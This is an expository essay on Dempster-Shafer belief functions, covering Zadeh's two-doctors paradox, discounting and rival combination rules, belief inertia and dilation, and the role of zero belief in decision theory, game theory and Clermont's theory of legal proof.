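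Dezert, Tchamova and Han, in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, consider a similar case "abnormal" because the second source has no effect, even though it is informative and conflicts with the first. Xu, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Make evidence theory probabilistic again*, defend the result. They argue that the first source "categorically denies" an answer by leaving it out of every focal set, and the second does not distinguish between the remaining answers, so the result is correct if the first source is fully reliable. They point out that Bayes' rule relies on the same assumption, which they regard as a limitation of both Bayes' rule and Dempster's rule.

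### Zadeh's two doctors

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory, devised the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in 1979. He repeated it in 1984 when he reviewed Shafer's book for the magazine of AAAI, a society for artificial intelligence researchers. Two doctors examine a patient who has a tumour, meningitis or concussion. The first gives tumour a mass of 0.99 and meningitis 0.01. The second gives concussion 0.99 and meningitis 0.01. (Some accounts make tumour the shared diagnosis, which does not affect the arithmetic.)

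| | Second doctor: concussion (0.99) | Second doctor: meningitis (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor: tumour (0.99) | 0.9801: contradiction | 0.0099: contradiction |
| First doctor: meningitis (0.01) | 0.0099: contradiction | 0.0001: meningitis |

The conflict is 0.9801 + 0.0099 + 0.0099 = 0.9999. The only combination left is the one where both doctors' masses are for meningitis, and rescaling gives meningitis a mass of 0.0001/0.0001 = 1. The rule makes meningitis certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

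Zadeh blamed the rescaling. He compared it to a defence minister asking experts about a submarine in territorial waters and then averaging their opinions, leaving out every expert who thinks there is no submarine.

The zeros in the doctors' opinions explain the result better. The first doctor's masses give concussion a plausibility of zero, so the belief that the patient does *not* have concussion is 1. The second doctor's masses rule out tumour in the same way. Each doctor has therefore ruled out the other's main diagnosis. Someone who mistakes these zeros for a lack of evidence would wrongly expect the other doctor's opinion to supply the missing evidence.

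Taken literally, the two opinions leave only meningitis. If a scan conclusively excludes concussion and a blood test conclusively excludes a tumour, a patient who has one of the three conditions must have meningitis, however unlikely that seemed after either test alone.

This also explains why the size of the doctors' doubts doesn't affect the result. If they give meningitis masses of p and q, both above zero, the rule gives it a combined mass of pq/pq = 1. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) describes this independence from p and q as even harder to accept than Zadeh's original result.

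### One per cent of doubt

Few doctors would claim to have excluded a disease with complete certainty. Shafer's method for a source that may be unreliable is called discounting. If the source has reliability α, one multiplies all its masses by α and adds the missing 1 − α to the mass of the whole frame. Denœux (2026), in *Uncertainty modelling in AI and engineering*, gives the effect on the two functions:

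- the belief in A becomes α × Bel(A), for every A except the whole frame
- the plausibility of A becomes 1 − α + α × Pl(A), for every A except the contradiction.

Discounting therefore leaves a belief of zero at zero but raises a plausibility of zero to 1 − α.

With α = 0.99, each doctor's main diagnosis has a mass of 0.9801, meningitis has 0.0099 and the whole frame has 0.01. The products before rescaling are

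tumour: 0.9801 × 0.01 = 0.009801

concussion: 0.01 × 0.9801 = 0.009801

meningitis: 0.0099² + 2 × 0.0099 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000296

whole frame: 0.01² = 0.0001.

They add up to about 0.02, and dividing by this total gives:

| | Belief without discounting | Plausibility without discounting | Belief with 1% discounted | Plausibility with 1% discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 0 | 0 | 0.490 | 0.495 |
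| Concussion | 0 | 0 | 0.490 | 0.495 |
| Meningitis | 1 | 1 | 0.015 | 0.020 |

The tumour now gets its support from the combination in which the first doctor is right and the second doctor's opinion carries no information. That combination had no mass in the original example. Even a doubt of one in 10,000 about each doctor reduces the belief in meningitis from 1 to about 0.34, with about 0.33 each for tumour and concussion.

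### The rule or the inputs?

Critics of the rule cite this recalculation to argue that a sound rule should not turn certainty into near-disbelief because of a 1% change in its inputs. *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (2026) expresses the objection in terms of derivatives, which measure how fast the combined masses change as an input changes. These derivatives contain the factors 1/(1 − κ) and 1/(1 − κ)², which grow without limit as the conflict κ approaches 1. In Zadeh's example, 1/(1 − κ) is 10,000, and after discounting it is about 50. Training a neural network requires these derivatives, so using Dempster's rule for training would require keeping 1 − κ artificially away from zero. The paper instead uses a rule from Ronald Yager that moves the conflict to the whole frame and requires no division.

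As a simple precaution, one could reject the result whenever the conflict is high, but *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects that no theory determines where to set the limit. With a limit of 0.7, for example, one would accept a result with a conflict of 0.6999 and reject one with 0.7001.

Defenders blame the way Zadeh turned the doctors' opinions into masses. The computer scientist Rolf Haenni argued this in 2005, and *Zadeh Example*, a tutorial for the R package dst, develops the argument. The first doctor never considered concussion, so the tutorial gives that doctor a frame with only tumour and meningitis, and the second doctor a frame with only concussion and meningitis. It then assumes that at least one doctor is right, rather than both. The combined masses are 0.9801 on "tumour or concussion", 0.0099 on "tumour or meningitis", 0.0099 on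 "concussion or meningitis" and 0.0001 on meningitis alone.

Tumour and concussion then each have a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.99, while meningitis has a belief of 0.0001 and a plausibility of about 0.02. Anyone who looked only at the beliefs would still choose meningitis, because it is the only single disease with a belief above 0.

*DSmT*, which presents a rival theory of evidence, replies that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original unsolved. Haenni did change the example. But if each doctor really can rule out the other's diagnosis, the original needs no other solution. If they cannot, the masses in the original misrepresent their opinions.

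Denœux says that Dempster's rule assumes reliable sources, independent evidence and a correct frame, and that high conflict may mean one of these assumptions is false. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) simulates a situation in which they all hold. One model supports a claim and has decisive evidence with probability 0.8, while another opposes the claim and has decisive evidence with probability 0.3. A model with decisive evidence is always right, so the two can't both have it, and the simulation discards and redraws every case in which they do. Dempster's rule gives the claim a belief of 0.56/0.76 ≈ 0.737, and the simulated frequency was 0.736. In Zadeh's example, the same procedure would discard 9,999 out of every 10,000 draws, which would be good reason to question the set-up.

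Dezert and colleagues tried to settle the matter with an electrical circuit that had three lamps, one for each diagnosis, using masses of 0.9 and 0.1. One branch of the circuit sends 32.5 milliamps to the lamp for the first doctor's main diagnosis, 3.6 to the lamp for the shared one and none to the third, and the other branch does the same for the second doctor. With both branches on, the simulated currents were 32.5, 32.5 and 6.9 milliamps, or shares of about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Dezert and colleagues conclude that Dempster's rule is inconsistent with nature. However, the experiment shows only that currents add up. It does not test a rule for combining exclusions, because a branch that sends no current to a lamp does not prevent the other branch from lighting it, whereas a zero in the doctors' masses excludes a disease.

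The defenders have the better explanation of Zadeh's result, but discounting requires someone to choose α. Belief in meningitis falls from 0.34 at α = 0.9999 to 0.015 at α = 0.99, and a hospital is unlikely to know a doctor's reliability that precisely. *FNBT* (2025), on combining evidence when the frame may be incomplete, calls expert discounting subjective and costly. Xu and colleagues accept the need to allow for unreliable evidence but consider Shafer's method non-probabilistic because it gives the unreliable share directly to the whole frame. Their "evidential reasoning" rule holds that share back so that other evidence can distribute it among the subsets.

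### Leaving the conflict on the empty set

Smets's transferable belief model omits the rescaling. It combines masses by

m(A) = Σ m₁(B) × m₂(C), where B and C run over the pairs with B ∩ C = A,

and applies this to the empty set as well. In Zadeh's example, meningitis keeps its 0.0001 and the empty set receives the other 0.9999. This mass could mean that the sources conflict, which would be a reason to check the doctors' tests, or that the frame is incomplete, which would be a reason to look for a fourth disease. Fioretti takes the second view and uses the amount of conflicting evidence to measure the fear of unimagined events.

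When mass is left on the empty set, a plausibility of zero no longer makes the negation certain. Smets counts only non-empty sets towards belief and plausibility, so 1 − m(∅) replaces 1 in the formula that links them. In Zadeh's example, tumour still has a plausibility of zero, but the belief that the patient does not have a tumour is only 0.0001 instead of 1. The zero means only that none of the mass remaining on the listed diseases is consistent with a tumour. If m(∅) = 1, every proposition has a belief and a plausibility of zero, including the proposition that the patient has one of the three diseases.

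A plausibility of zero is still permanent under Smets's rule, since the proof did not depend on rescaling. Mass on the empty set is permanent too, because the empty set shares no answer with any other set. If a third doctor were certain of a tumour, m(∅) would rise from 0.9999 to 1, while Dempster's rule would give no result. *An Introduction to the DSm Theory* objects more generally that neither method responds properly to new sources once the conflict is high. *FNBT* adds that putting all the conflict on the empty set does not indicate which missing possibility has appeared.

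Other rules do allow a ruled-out proposition to return. Yager's rule treats conflict as ignorance and adds it to the mass of the whole frame. A rule from Dubois and Prade gives the mass of each contradictory pair to the union of its two sets, so that "tumour" and "concussion" together contribute to "tumour or concussion". *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* compares several of these rules on Zadeh's example with masses of 0.9 and 0.1. With the original masses, the results are:

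| Rule | Belief in tumour | Plausibility of tumour | Belief in meningitis | Plausibility of meningitis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Smets | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Yager | 0 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Dubois and Prade | 0 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |

Concussion has the same values as tumour. In this example, Dubois and Prade's rule gives the same masses as the tutorial's assumption that at least one doctor is right.

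Researchers continue to propose alternatives. *A Novel Method for Pignistic Information Fusion in the View of Z-number* (2025) argues that the two main diagnoses should each receive about 0.5, close to the result of discounting. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) calls Dempster's result "dictatorial" and proposes replacing the rule with possibility theory, assessing each disease from each doctor's opinion separately.

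Because Yager's rule lets ruled-out propositions return, its result can depend on the order in which sources are combined. Suppose that two sources are certain of A and a third is certain of "not A". Combining the two that agree gives A, and adding the third then moves all the mass to the whole frame, so the final belief in A is 0. If one of the first two is instead combined with the third, all the mass moves to the whole frame, and adding the remaining source then raises the belief in A to 1.

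## Whether evidence can lift a belief out of ignorance

Under Dempster's rule, evidence can never restore a proposition that has been ruled out, but it can support one about which nothing was known. Such a proposition starts with belief 0 and plausibility 1. The main rival theory, which philosophers call "imprecise probability", represents the same ignorance by a set containing every probability function and conditions each of them on new evidence. The proposition's initial lowest and highest probabilities are again 0 and 1, but new evidence has very different effects in the two theories.

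### Belief inertia

The philosopher Roger White described a test tube that contains one of two chemicals, here called C and D. Nobody knows how common either chemical is or how the tube came to be filled. A test that is right 90% of the time, whichever chemical is present, reports C. White thinks it is obvious that we should now be 90% confident in the report.

By Bayes' theorem, someone whose prior probability for C was x should now have

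P(C | report) = 0.9x / [0.9x + 0.1(1 − x)].

A prior of 0.5 becomes 0.9, a prior of 0.01 becomes about 0.08, and a prior of 0.001 becomes about 0.009. Every prior between 0 and 1 rises, but the set still ranges from 0 to 1, because a small enough prior can produce any low value after the update. A hundred more reports of C would not change this, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. Gong and Meng prove that the lower-bound rule and geometric conditioning both leave such a proposition with a lower value of 0 and an upper value of 1 after any information that already had some support.

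Leaving out the extreme priors would let the range move. If x lies between 0.1 and 0.9, the report narrows the range to between 0.5 and 0.99. With limits of 0.01 and 0.99, the new range is 0.08 to 0.999. The answer depends heavily on the limits, and someone who knows nothing about the tube has no reason to prefer one pair to the other. For this reason, James Joyce, a leading defender of sets of probabilities, rejects such limits on principle. In *Respecting evidence* (*Synthese*, 2022), Smith concludes that anyone using the theory must either ignore the test or start from evidence that nobody has.

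### Levi's coin

Levi examined a similar case decades earlier and reached a different conclusion. In his case, a coin's chance of landing heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, and nobody has any information about which. Someone tosses it once, and it lands heads.

If we condition every prior, we learn nothing about the coin, just as in the test tube example. Levi accepts this result, writing that "from nothing one gets nothing." He sees Dempster's work, like Fisher's fiducial method, as an attempt to get something from nothing.

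Dempster's method, as Levi describes it, keeps only the priors that gave the observed result its highest probability. If x is the prior probability that the chance of heads is 0.6 rather than 0.4, the probability of heads is 0.4 + 0.2x. This is highest when x = 1, so the method keeps only the prior that gives the 0.6 chance a probability of 1. A single head therefore makes the 0.6 chance certain, and a single tail would have made the 0.4 chance certain. Levi says this is learning from experience "too quickly".

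Belief functions can avoid both extremes. Smets's generalised Bayesian theorem, from *Belief Functions* (1993), starts with what one would believe about the toss under each hypothesis. It turns these beliefs into separate pieces of evidence and combines them by Dempster's rule. For Levi's coin, the calculation works as if there were one toss for each possible chance:

| If the chance is 0.6 | If the chance is 0.4 | Mass | What a head then supports |
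|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | either chance |
| heads | tails | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.6 |
| tails | heads | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.4 |
| tails | tails | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | neither (discarded) |

After a head, the rule discards the last row and divides the other masses by 0.76. The belief that the chance is 0.6 rises from 0 to 0.36/0.76 ≈ 0.47, and its plausibility falls from 1 to 0.60/0.76 ≈ 0.79.

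| | Lowest value, or belief, for a chance of 0.6 | Highest value, or plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 0 | 1 |
| Conditioning every prior | 0 | 1 |
| Keeping the priors that made heads most probable | 1 | 1 |
| Generalised Bayesian theorem | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The last row looks the most sensible, but it makes the belief in heads before the toss too low. Only the first combination guarantees heads, so the belief is 0.24, although everyone knows that the chance of heads is at least 0.4.

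Levi had already shown that any belief function for this coin must have some such defect. Consider the proposition that the coin lands on its favoured side, meaning heads if the chance of heads is 0.6 and tails if it is 0.4. This proposition has a chance of 0.6 either way, so its belief and plausibility should both be 0.6. Every focal set would then lie wholly inside or wholly outside it. A focal set inside "heads" would therefore have to contain a single possibility, such as "the chance of heads is 0.6 and the coin lands heads". But that would support a particular chance, and there is no evidence for either one, so the belief in heads would be zero. The generalised Bayesian theorem gives heads a belief above zero only by getting the favoured side wrong too, with a belief of 0.36 and a plausibility of 0.84.

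Levi thought the problem serious enough to discredit Dempster's approach. Smets could answer, as in *The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model* (2013), that belief is not meant to be a bound on a chance. That answer is weak here because the theorem uses the known chances as degrees of belief under each hypothesis. If 0.6 is the right belief in heads under one hypothesis and 0.4 under the other, it is hard to see why being unsure which hypothesis is true should lower the belief to 0.24.

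### A fair coin and an unknown proposition

White also devised a puzzle in which sets of probabilities seem to lose information. You have no idea whether a proposition X is true, but a friend knows. The friend paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell heads from tails, then writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side. The coin is tossed and lands showing "X". You now know that it fell heads if and only if X is true.

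Suppose a probability function gave X the value x before the toss. Since the coin is fair, "heads and X" had probability x/2 and "tails and not X" had (1 − x)/2. These are the only possibilities left, so

P(heads | "X" is showing) = (x/2) / [x/2 + (1 − x)/2] = x.

Every function in the set used to give heads a probability of 0.5, but each now gives heads the same probability it gave X. The range for heads therefore widens from 0.5 to everything between 0 and 1. If "not X" had shown, the probability of heads would be 1 − x, and the range would widen just as much. This is an example of dilation, in which a range becomes wider whatever one learns. Gong and Meng credit the statistician I. J. Good with discovering it in 1974.

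Dempster conditioning starts with a mass of 0.5 on heads and 0.5 on tails, without dividing either between X and "not X". The message moves the first mass to "heads and X" and the second to "tails and not X", as in the story of the boxer and the wrestler:

| | Heads before | Heads after | X before | X after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning every prior | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Dempster conditioning | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |

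Dilation is sometimes reasonable. Gong and Meng imagine a clinical trial in which one of two patients, Oreta and Tang, will receive treatment I and the other treatment II, chosen at random. Before the draw, the probability that Oreta will improve more is 1/2 by symmetry. Once the patients know who gets which treatment, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1, and keeping it at 1/2 would be unjustified because nobody knows which treatment works better.

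*Constriction for Sets of Probabilities* (Caprio and Seidenfeld, 2023) gives a version with two tosses of a fair coin that may be linked in an unknown way. Let p be the probability that both land heads, which can be anything from 0 to 1/2. After a head on the first toss, the probability of a second head is 2p, which can be anything from 0 to 1. If p = 1/4, the tosses are independent. *Independence with Lower and Upper Probabilities* (2013) reports a general theorem that dilation can occur only if the set of probability functions includes one under which the two events are independent. In White's puzzle, this is the function with x = 1/2, under which seeing "X" tells you nothing about heads.

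### Smith's case for belief functions

Smith argues that defenders of sets of probabilities confuse a lack of evidence with indecision. Someone with a moderate amount of money may find it hard to decide what to buy, but the position of someone with no money is simple, because they can't buy anything. Similarly, someone without evidence has no reason to believe any particular answer, and zero belief in each answer expresses this directly. Smith considers testimony that points only to a group, as in Smets's murder case, to be definite but not specific.

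On this view, White's painted coin supports Dempster conditioning. Nothing has cast doubt on the coin's fairness, so the belief in heads should stay at 0.5. White would object to the other result, a belief of 0.5 in X, because he thinks seeing "X" should not affect one's confidence in X. Smith replies that the coin is testimony with a random chance of error. If the friend had written the true statement on both sides, seeing "X" would be strong evidence for X. If the friend had written it on one face of a 100-sided die and the false statement on the other 99, seeing "X" would justify a belief of only 0.01 in X. The coin's report has a 50% chance of being true, so it justifies a belief of 0.5.

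For the test tube, Smith puts 0.9 on C and 0.1 on the whole frame. The belief in C rises from 0 to 0.9, as White wanted, while the belief in D stays at zero. But the 0.1 seems to be in the wrong place. White's test always reports one of the two chemicals, so if it wrongly reports C, the tube contains D. By the reasoning Smith applies to the die, the 0.1 should go to D. This gives an ordinary probability function, the same one a Bayesian with a prior of 0.5 would reach. The generalised Bayesian theorem gives a third answer, with beliefs of about 0.89 in C and 0.01 in D. All three methods avoid inertia, but only the first leaves D without any support after the report.

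### Where the 0.5 comes from

Joyce defends dilation by arguing that the painted coin's message is relevant to heads. If you were nearly sure of X, seeing "X" would make you nearly sure of heads, and if you were nearly sure that X was false, it would make you nearly sure of tails. Since you don't know how confident to be in X, Joyce thinks you no longer know how confident to be in heads. Smith accepts both conditional claims but denies that they apply to someone with no opinion about X. He thinks Joyce explains how sets of probabilities produce dilation but doesn't show that dilation is correct.

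A more damaging reply is that Dempster conditioning raises the belief in X to 0.5 whichever side shows. Gong and Meng call this "contraction", the opposite of dilation, and say that "it is as if some knowledge is created out of thin air". If every possible result would eliminate all the values except 0.5, you could have eliminated them before the toss by reasoning alone. Smith could answer that there is no testimony to rely on before the toss, but you already know that some is coming and that it will justify the same belief whatever the result.

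Caprio and Seidenfeld prove that conditioning every prior cannot have this effect in an experiment with finitely many possible results. Each function's earlier probability is an average of its later ones, so conditioning cannot raise the lowest value under every result, or lower the highest value under every result. They find an exception with infinitely many results, but it requires a range that excludes its endpoints, such as all the values strictly between 0.4 and 0.6.

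Defenders of sets of probabilities can also say that the 0.5 comes from an unjustified assumption of independence. Before you look at the coin, the side facing up has a 50% chance of carrying the true statement. Smith keeps the 50% after seeing that this side says "X". For a Bayesian, that is correct only if the message is equally likely to be true whatever it says. But if X has probability x, the message has probability x of being true if it says "X" and 1 − x if it says "not X", and these are equal only if x = 0.5. Keeping the 50% therefore amounts to treating X as just as likely as its negation, which is the judgement belief functions were supposed to avoid.

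Gong and Meng's treatment of the boxer and the wrestler also applies here. They let the coin's 0.5 carry over to the other question only if the coin settles that question. In White's puzzle, X was true or false before the toss, and the coin could just as well have shown "not X". By this test, the match between the coin and the truth is a coincidence, so dilation is the better answer.

Smets rejects the objection's premise. *Jeffrey's rule of conditioning generalized to belief functions* (2013) says that the only way to avoid Bayesian criticisms of this kind is to deny that every space has a probability measure. If X has no prior probability, there is no x to compare with 0.5. This position is consistent, but users of the theory still have to judge whether a message's reliability is unrelated to its content. According to *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* (2003), Shafer's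 decision to define belief functions without an underlying probability space made the independence assumption "even more problematic".

A mistaken judgement of independence can make irrelevant evidence appear to reduce ignorance. Suppose that Levi's two hypotheses were about tomorrow's weather, and that the coin was fair under both. The generalised Bayesian theorem then gives a mass of 0.25 to each of the four combinations of results under the two hypotheses. After a head, the rule discards one combination, which leaves each hypothesis with a belief of 1/3. After ten heads, each has a belief of nearly 1/2. The tosses have no bearing on the weather, but the calculation treats the result under one hypothesis as independent of the result under the other, although there is only one coin. A careful user would put 0.5 on heads and 0.5 on tails without mentioning the weather, and the belief in both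 hypotheses would stay at zero.

Gong and Meng point out that avoiding sure loss and learning from complete ignorance both seem like basic requirements, yet none of the three conditioning rules they studied meets both. Dempster conditioning can lead to sure loss, as in the puzzle of the three prisoners, and the lower-bound rule cannot learn from complete ignorance. They suggest that which failure matters more depends on what the numbers are for. A wider range is harmless to someone setting betting prices, because it only means turning down more bets, but it is a setback for someone trying to narrow down an unknown quantity. They also regard dilation as a useful warning that a model lacks some information about how its parts are related.

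*Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) tries to repair sets of probabilities by adding levels of confidence above the first. Dilation can still occur at the lower levels, but the highest level implies ordinary confidences that effectively do not dilate. The solution rests partly on a conjecture.

### The same data, divided differently

At the symposium where Levi presented his coin example, Seidenfeld criticized a different part of Shafer's theory, the use of Dempster's rule in place of conditioning. In *Statistical Evidence and Belief Functions* (1981), he objects that the result can depend on how one divides the data. He welcomes the use of zero for ignorance, though he would read it as the lower end of a range of probabilities.

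In his 1976 book, Shafer proposed a convention for turning statistical data into degrees of belief. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the chance it gives to the observed data. The belief in a set of hypotheses A is

Bel(A) = 1 − (highest likelihood outside A) / (highest likelihood of all).

Suppose a bent coin has a chance of either 0.9 or 0.3 of landing heads, and two tosses give a head and then a tail. The likelihood of the 0.9 chance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the likelihood of the 0.3 chance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The belief in the 0.3 chance is therefore 1 − 0.09/0.21 = 4/7, and the belief in the 0.9 chance is zero.

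One could instead apply the convention to each toss and combine the results. The head gives the 0.9 chance a belief of 1 − 0.3/0.9 = 2/3, and the tail gives the 0.3 chance a belief of 1 − 0.1/0.7 = 6/7. Dempster's rule discards the conflict of 12/21 and rescales the rest:

| | Belief in 0.9 | Belief in 0.3 | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafer's convention, both tosses at once | 0 | 4/7 | 3/7 |
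| Shafer's convention, one toss at a time | 2/9 | 6/9 | 1/9 |
| Generalised Bayesian theorem, either way | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.07 |

The same two tosses give the 0.9 chance no support under one method and some support under the other. Shafer preferred to treat the tosses separately because this reveals the conflict between them. Seidenfeld replied that one could then create more and more conflict by summarising the same tosses in different ways, such as the share of heads in every third toss, and combining the summaries.

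The generalised Bayesian theorem avoids this problem when the tosses are independent. Walley (1987), in *Belief Function Representations of Statistical Evidence*, worked out more generally which representations of evidence let people combine independent observations by Dempster's rule. But no choice of representation helps when people divide the data into parts that are not independent.

In Seidenfeld's main example, two instruments measure the same series of objects, and their errors each follow a standard normal distribution, with an unknown correlation between them. The errors of either instrument alone carry no information about the correlation, so each set of errors gives a vacuous belief function. Combining two vacuous belief functions gives another vacuous one, so someone who divides the data by instrument stays completely ignorant of the correlation however many measurements there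 are, even though they could learn a great deal about it by keeping the errors in pairs.

Shafer limits the rule to distinct bodies of evidence, which excludes this division of the data. Seidenfeld objects that the theory provides no general way to tell when evidence is distinct, whereas a Bayesian can calculate whether two observations are independent. He asks how Shafer knows, for example, that the traces of an old roof in his attic are independent of what his neighbour said about the quarry office. Seidenfeld would rather keep conditioning and apply it to sets of probabilities, as Levi does. He admits that little of classical statistics would survive in Levi's theory, but isn't sure that classical statistics is worth saving.

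## What zero belief means for decisions and for courts

People who act on evidence need to know which possibilities they can ignore. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a test that uses pairs of bets differing only in what they pay if an event E happens. If a person is indifferent between the two bets in every such pair, E is "null" for that person. In ordinary expected-utility theory, the null events are those with probability zero. With belief functions, they could be the events with zero belief or only those with zero plausibility.

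### Bets against Bob and Dan

The answer depends on how people value bets. Economists often use Choquet expected utility, which David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 for beliefs that do not add up like probabilities. Eichberger and Kelsey (2004), in *Sequential Two-Player Games with Ambiguity*, give the formula. If a bet's possible payoffs, measured in utility, are x₁ to xₖ, then

value = Σ xᵢ × [Bel(payoff is at least xᵢ) − Bel(payoff is more than xᵢ)].

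A focal set adds its mass to the bracket for xᵢ only if it lies inside "at least xᵢ" but not inside "more than xᵢ". This happens when xᵢ is the worst payoff in that focal set. For a belief function, therefore,

value = Σ m(B) × (worst payoff in B), where B runs over the focal sets.

In the theft, the log and the alibis put 0.3 on {Ann}, 0.5 on {Bob, Cal} and 0.2 on {Ann, Bob, Cal}. Some bets then have these values:

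| Bet | Worst payoff in {Ann} | Worst payoff in {Bob, Cal} | Worst payoff in {Ann, Bob, Cal} | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for certain | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 unless Bob did it | 100 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 100 unless Dan did it | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 if Bob did it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 if Cal did it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 if Bob or Cal did it | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

The belief in "not Bob" is 0.3, so a bet that pays 100 unless Bob did it is worth only 30. Bob's guilt is therefore not a null event, although the belief in it is zero. Someone who would lose 100 if Bob were guilty would pay up to 70 to insure against it. A bet that pays 100 unless Dan did it is worth as much as a sure 100, and nobody would pay to insure against Dan's guilt.

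Under Jaffray's pessimistic rule, a ticket that pays 100 only if Bob did it is worth nothing by itself, but it adds 50 in value for someone who already holds a ticket on Cal.

Bob's weight in a decision is thus 0, 0.5 or 0.7, depending on which other suspects bring a better payoff, while Dan's is always 0. Sarin and Wakker (1998) propose using such weights, instead of the non-additive beliefs, to measure how likely a person considers an event.

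### Why the null events are the ruled-out ones

For a belief function, an event E is null exactly when Pl(E) = 0. The proof has two parts.

Suppose that Pl(E) = 0. Then no focal set overlaps E, so the worst payoff in every focal set comes from an answer outside E. Changing the payoffs on E doesn't change any of these worst payoffs, so the value of the bet stays the same and E is null.

Now suppose that Pl(E) > 0. Compare a sure 100 with a bet that pays 100 unless E happens. The two differ only on E. The sure payment is worth 100, and the bet is worth

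100 × Bel(not E) = 100 × [1 − Pl(E)],

which is less than 100. The person prefers the sure payment, so E is not null.

Bob still matters under a rule that considers more than the worst payoff in each focal set. *Optimism and Pessimism in Games* (Eichberger and Kelsey, 2013) uses a more general rule that averages the worst-case and best-case values, and the null events are the same under this rule. If E has plausibility zero, changing the payoffs on E affects neither the worst nor the best payoff in any focal set. If E is plausible, the bet against E is still worth less than a sure 100 to anyone who gives the worst case some weight. A complete optimist, who gives it none, would still value a ticket on E at 100 × Pl(E), which is more than zero.

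### The support of a belief in game theory

Game theorists face a similar question about what players should expect from their opponents. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. One can also define it by requiring every strategy in the "support" of a player's belief about an opponent to be a best response for that opponent. When beliefs are probabilities, the support contains the strategies with positive probability, and all other strategies are null.

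Non-additive beliefs allow several definitions. James Dow and Sérgio Werlang defined a support in 1994 as a smallest possible set whose complement has belief zero. Massimo Marinacci's definition, from 2000, includes each strategy that has positive belief by itself. One could also include every strategy with positive plausibility, which would leave out only the null ones. Treating the five suspects as if they were strategies shows how far the definitions differ:

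| Definition | Support given the log and the alibis | Support under complete ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Marinacci | Ann | empty |
| Dow and Werlang | Ann and Bob, or Ann and Cal | any one suspect |
| Positive plausibility | Ann, Bob and Cal | all five suspects |

*Nash Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty* credits Dow and Werlang, and also Marinacci, with proving that equilibria exist under their respective definitions. The third definition would fit Savage's test best, but according to Eichberger and Kelsey's 2013 paper, earlier work found that it leads to nearly the same predictions as Nash equilibrium. Theorists who wanted to explain how uncertainty about an opponent changes behaviour therefore chose a smaller support.

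The drawback of Dow and Werlang's definition is that strategies outside the support can still affect a player's choice. Eichberger and Kelsey (2004) call this a substantial objection but consider it misplaced in games. They later describe the excluded strategies as unlikely but not ruled out, perhaps because the opponent may be irrational. This defence is reasonable if "support" means what a player expects, but the support then omits some strategies that the player has to take into account.

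When an opponent makes a move that had probability zero, Bayes' rule puts no restriction on what a player then believes, so many different equilibria are possible. Eichberger and Kelsey narrow them down with Dempster conditioning, which requires only that the move have positive plausibility.

### Clermont's theory of proof

In most American civil cases, the plaintiff must prove each element of the claim by a "preponderance of the evidence", which lawyers often interpret as a probability above 0.5. Clermont (2015), in *Trial by Traditional Probability, Relative Plausibility, or Belief Function?*, argues that this interpretation fails at the start of a trial. If jurors who know nothing begin at 0.5, the slightest evidence should defeat a silent defendant, but in practice the judge would end such a case in the defendant's favour. Jurors cannot begin at a probability of zero either, because no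 evidence could then change their minds.

Clermont proposes that the belief in a claim S and the belief in its negation both start at zero, with everything uncommitted. The evidence then moves some of the uncommitted belief to one side or the other. At the end, jurors set aside whatever is still uncommitted, and the plaintiff wins if

Bel(S) > Bel(not S).

In one of Clermont's examples, three witnesses of varying quality identify Tom as the perpetrator. The belief that he did it is 0.5, the belief that he did not is 0.2, and 0.3 remains uncommitted. This meets the preponderance standard because 0.5 exceeds 0.2. In the theft example, a civil claim against Ann would fail because the belief that she did it is 0.3 and the belief that she did not is 0.5. A claim against Bob would also fail, by 0 to 0.3, but the claim that either Bob or Cal did it would succeed by 0.5 to 0.3.

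Defendants may stay silent under this rule because weaknesses in the plaintiff's own evidence can lead jurors to disbelieve the claim. But a silent defendant can still lose. Belief stays uncommitted when someone else is merely possibly responsible, and uncommitted belief does not count for the defendant, so the plaintiff need not disprove every alternative. If the plaintiff presents no evidence, belief in the claim and belief in its negation are both zero, and the plaintiff loses because the first must be greater than the second.

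The "burden of production" requires the plaintiff to present enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find in the plaintiff's favour. If nothing supports the defendant, any belief above zero in the plaintiff's claim would seem to be enough. Clermont avoids this result by using a seven-step scale, from "slightest possibility" to "almost certainty", and treating the lowest step as zero. The plaintiff must reach at least the second step, "reasonable possibility". Once the plaintiff has done so, a jury may find against a silent defendant on quite weak evidence.

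This also explains how courts can decide a case by a tiny margin without letting every weak case proceed. In *Livanovitch v. Livanovitch* (1926), a Vermont court held that a preponderance is enough "though the scales drop but a feather's weight". On Clermont's account, a difference that small can decide between two bodies of evidence, but evidence that slight does not satisfy the burden of production on its own.

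Clermont also cites the rule that a plaintiff cannot meet the burden of production just by persuading the jury to disbelieve the defendant's denial. This rule fits belief functions well because when jurors reject a denial, the support it gave to "not S" becomes uncommitted, and the belief in S does not change.

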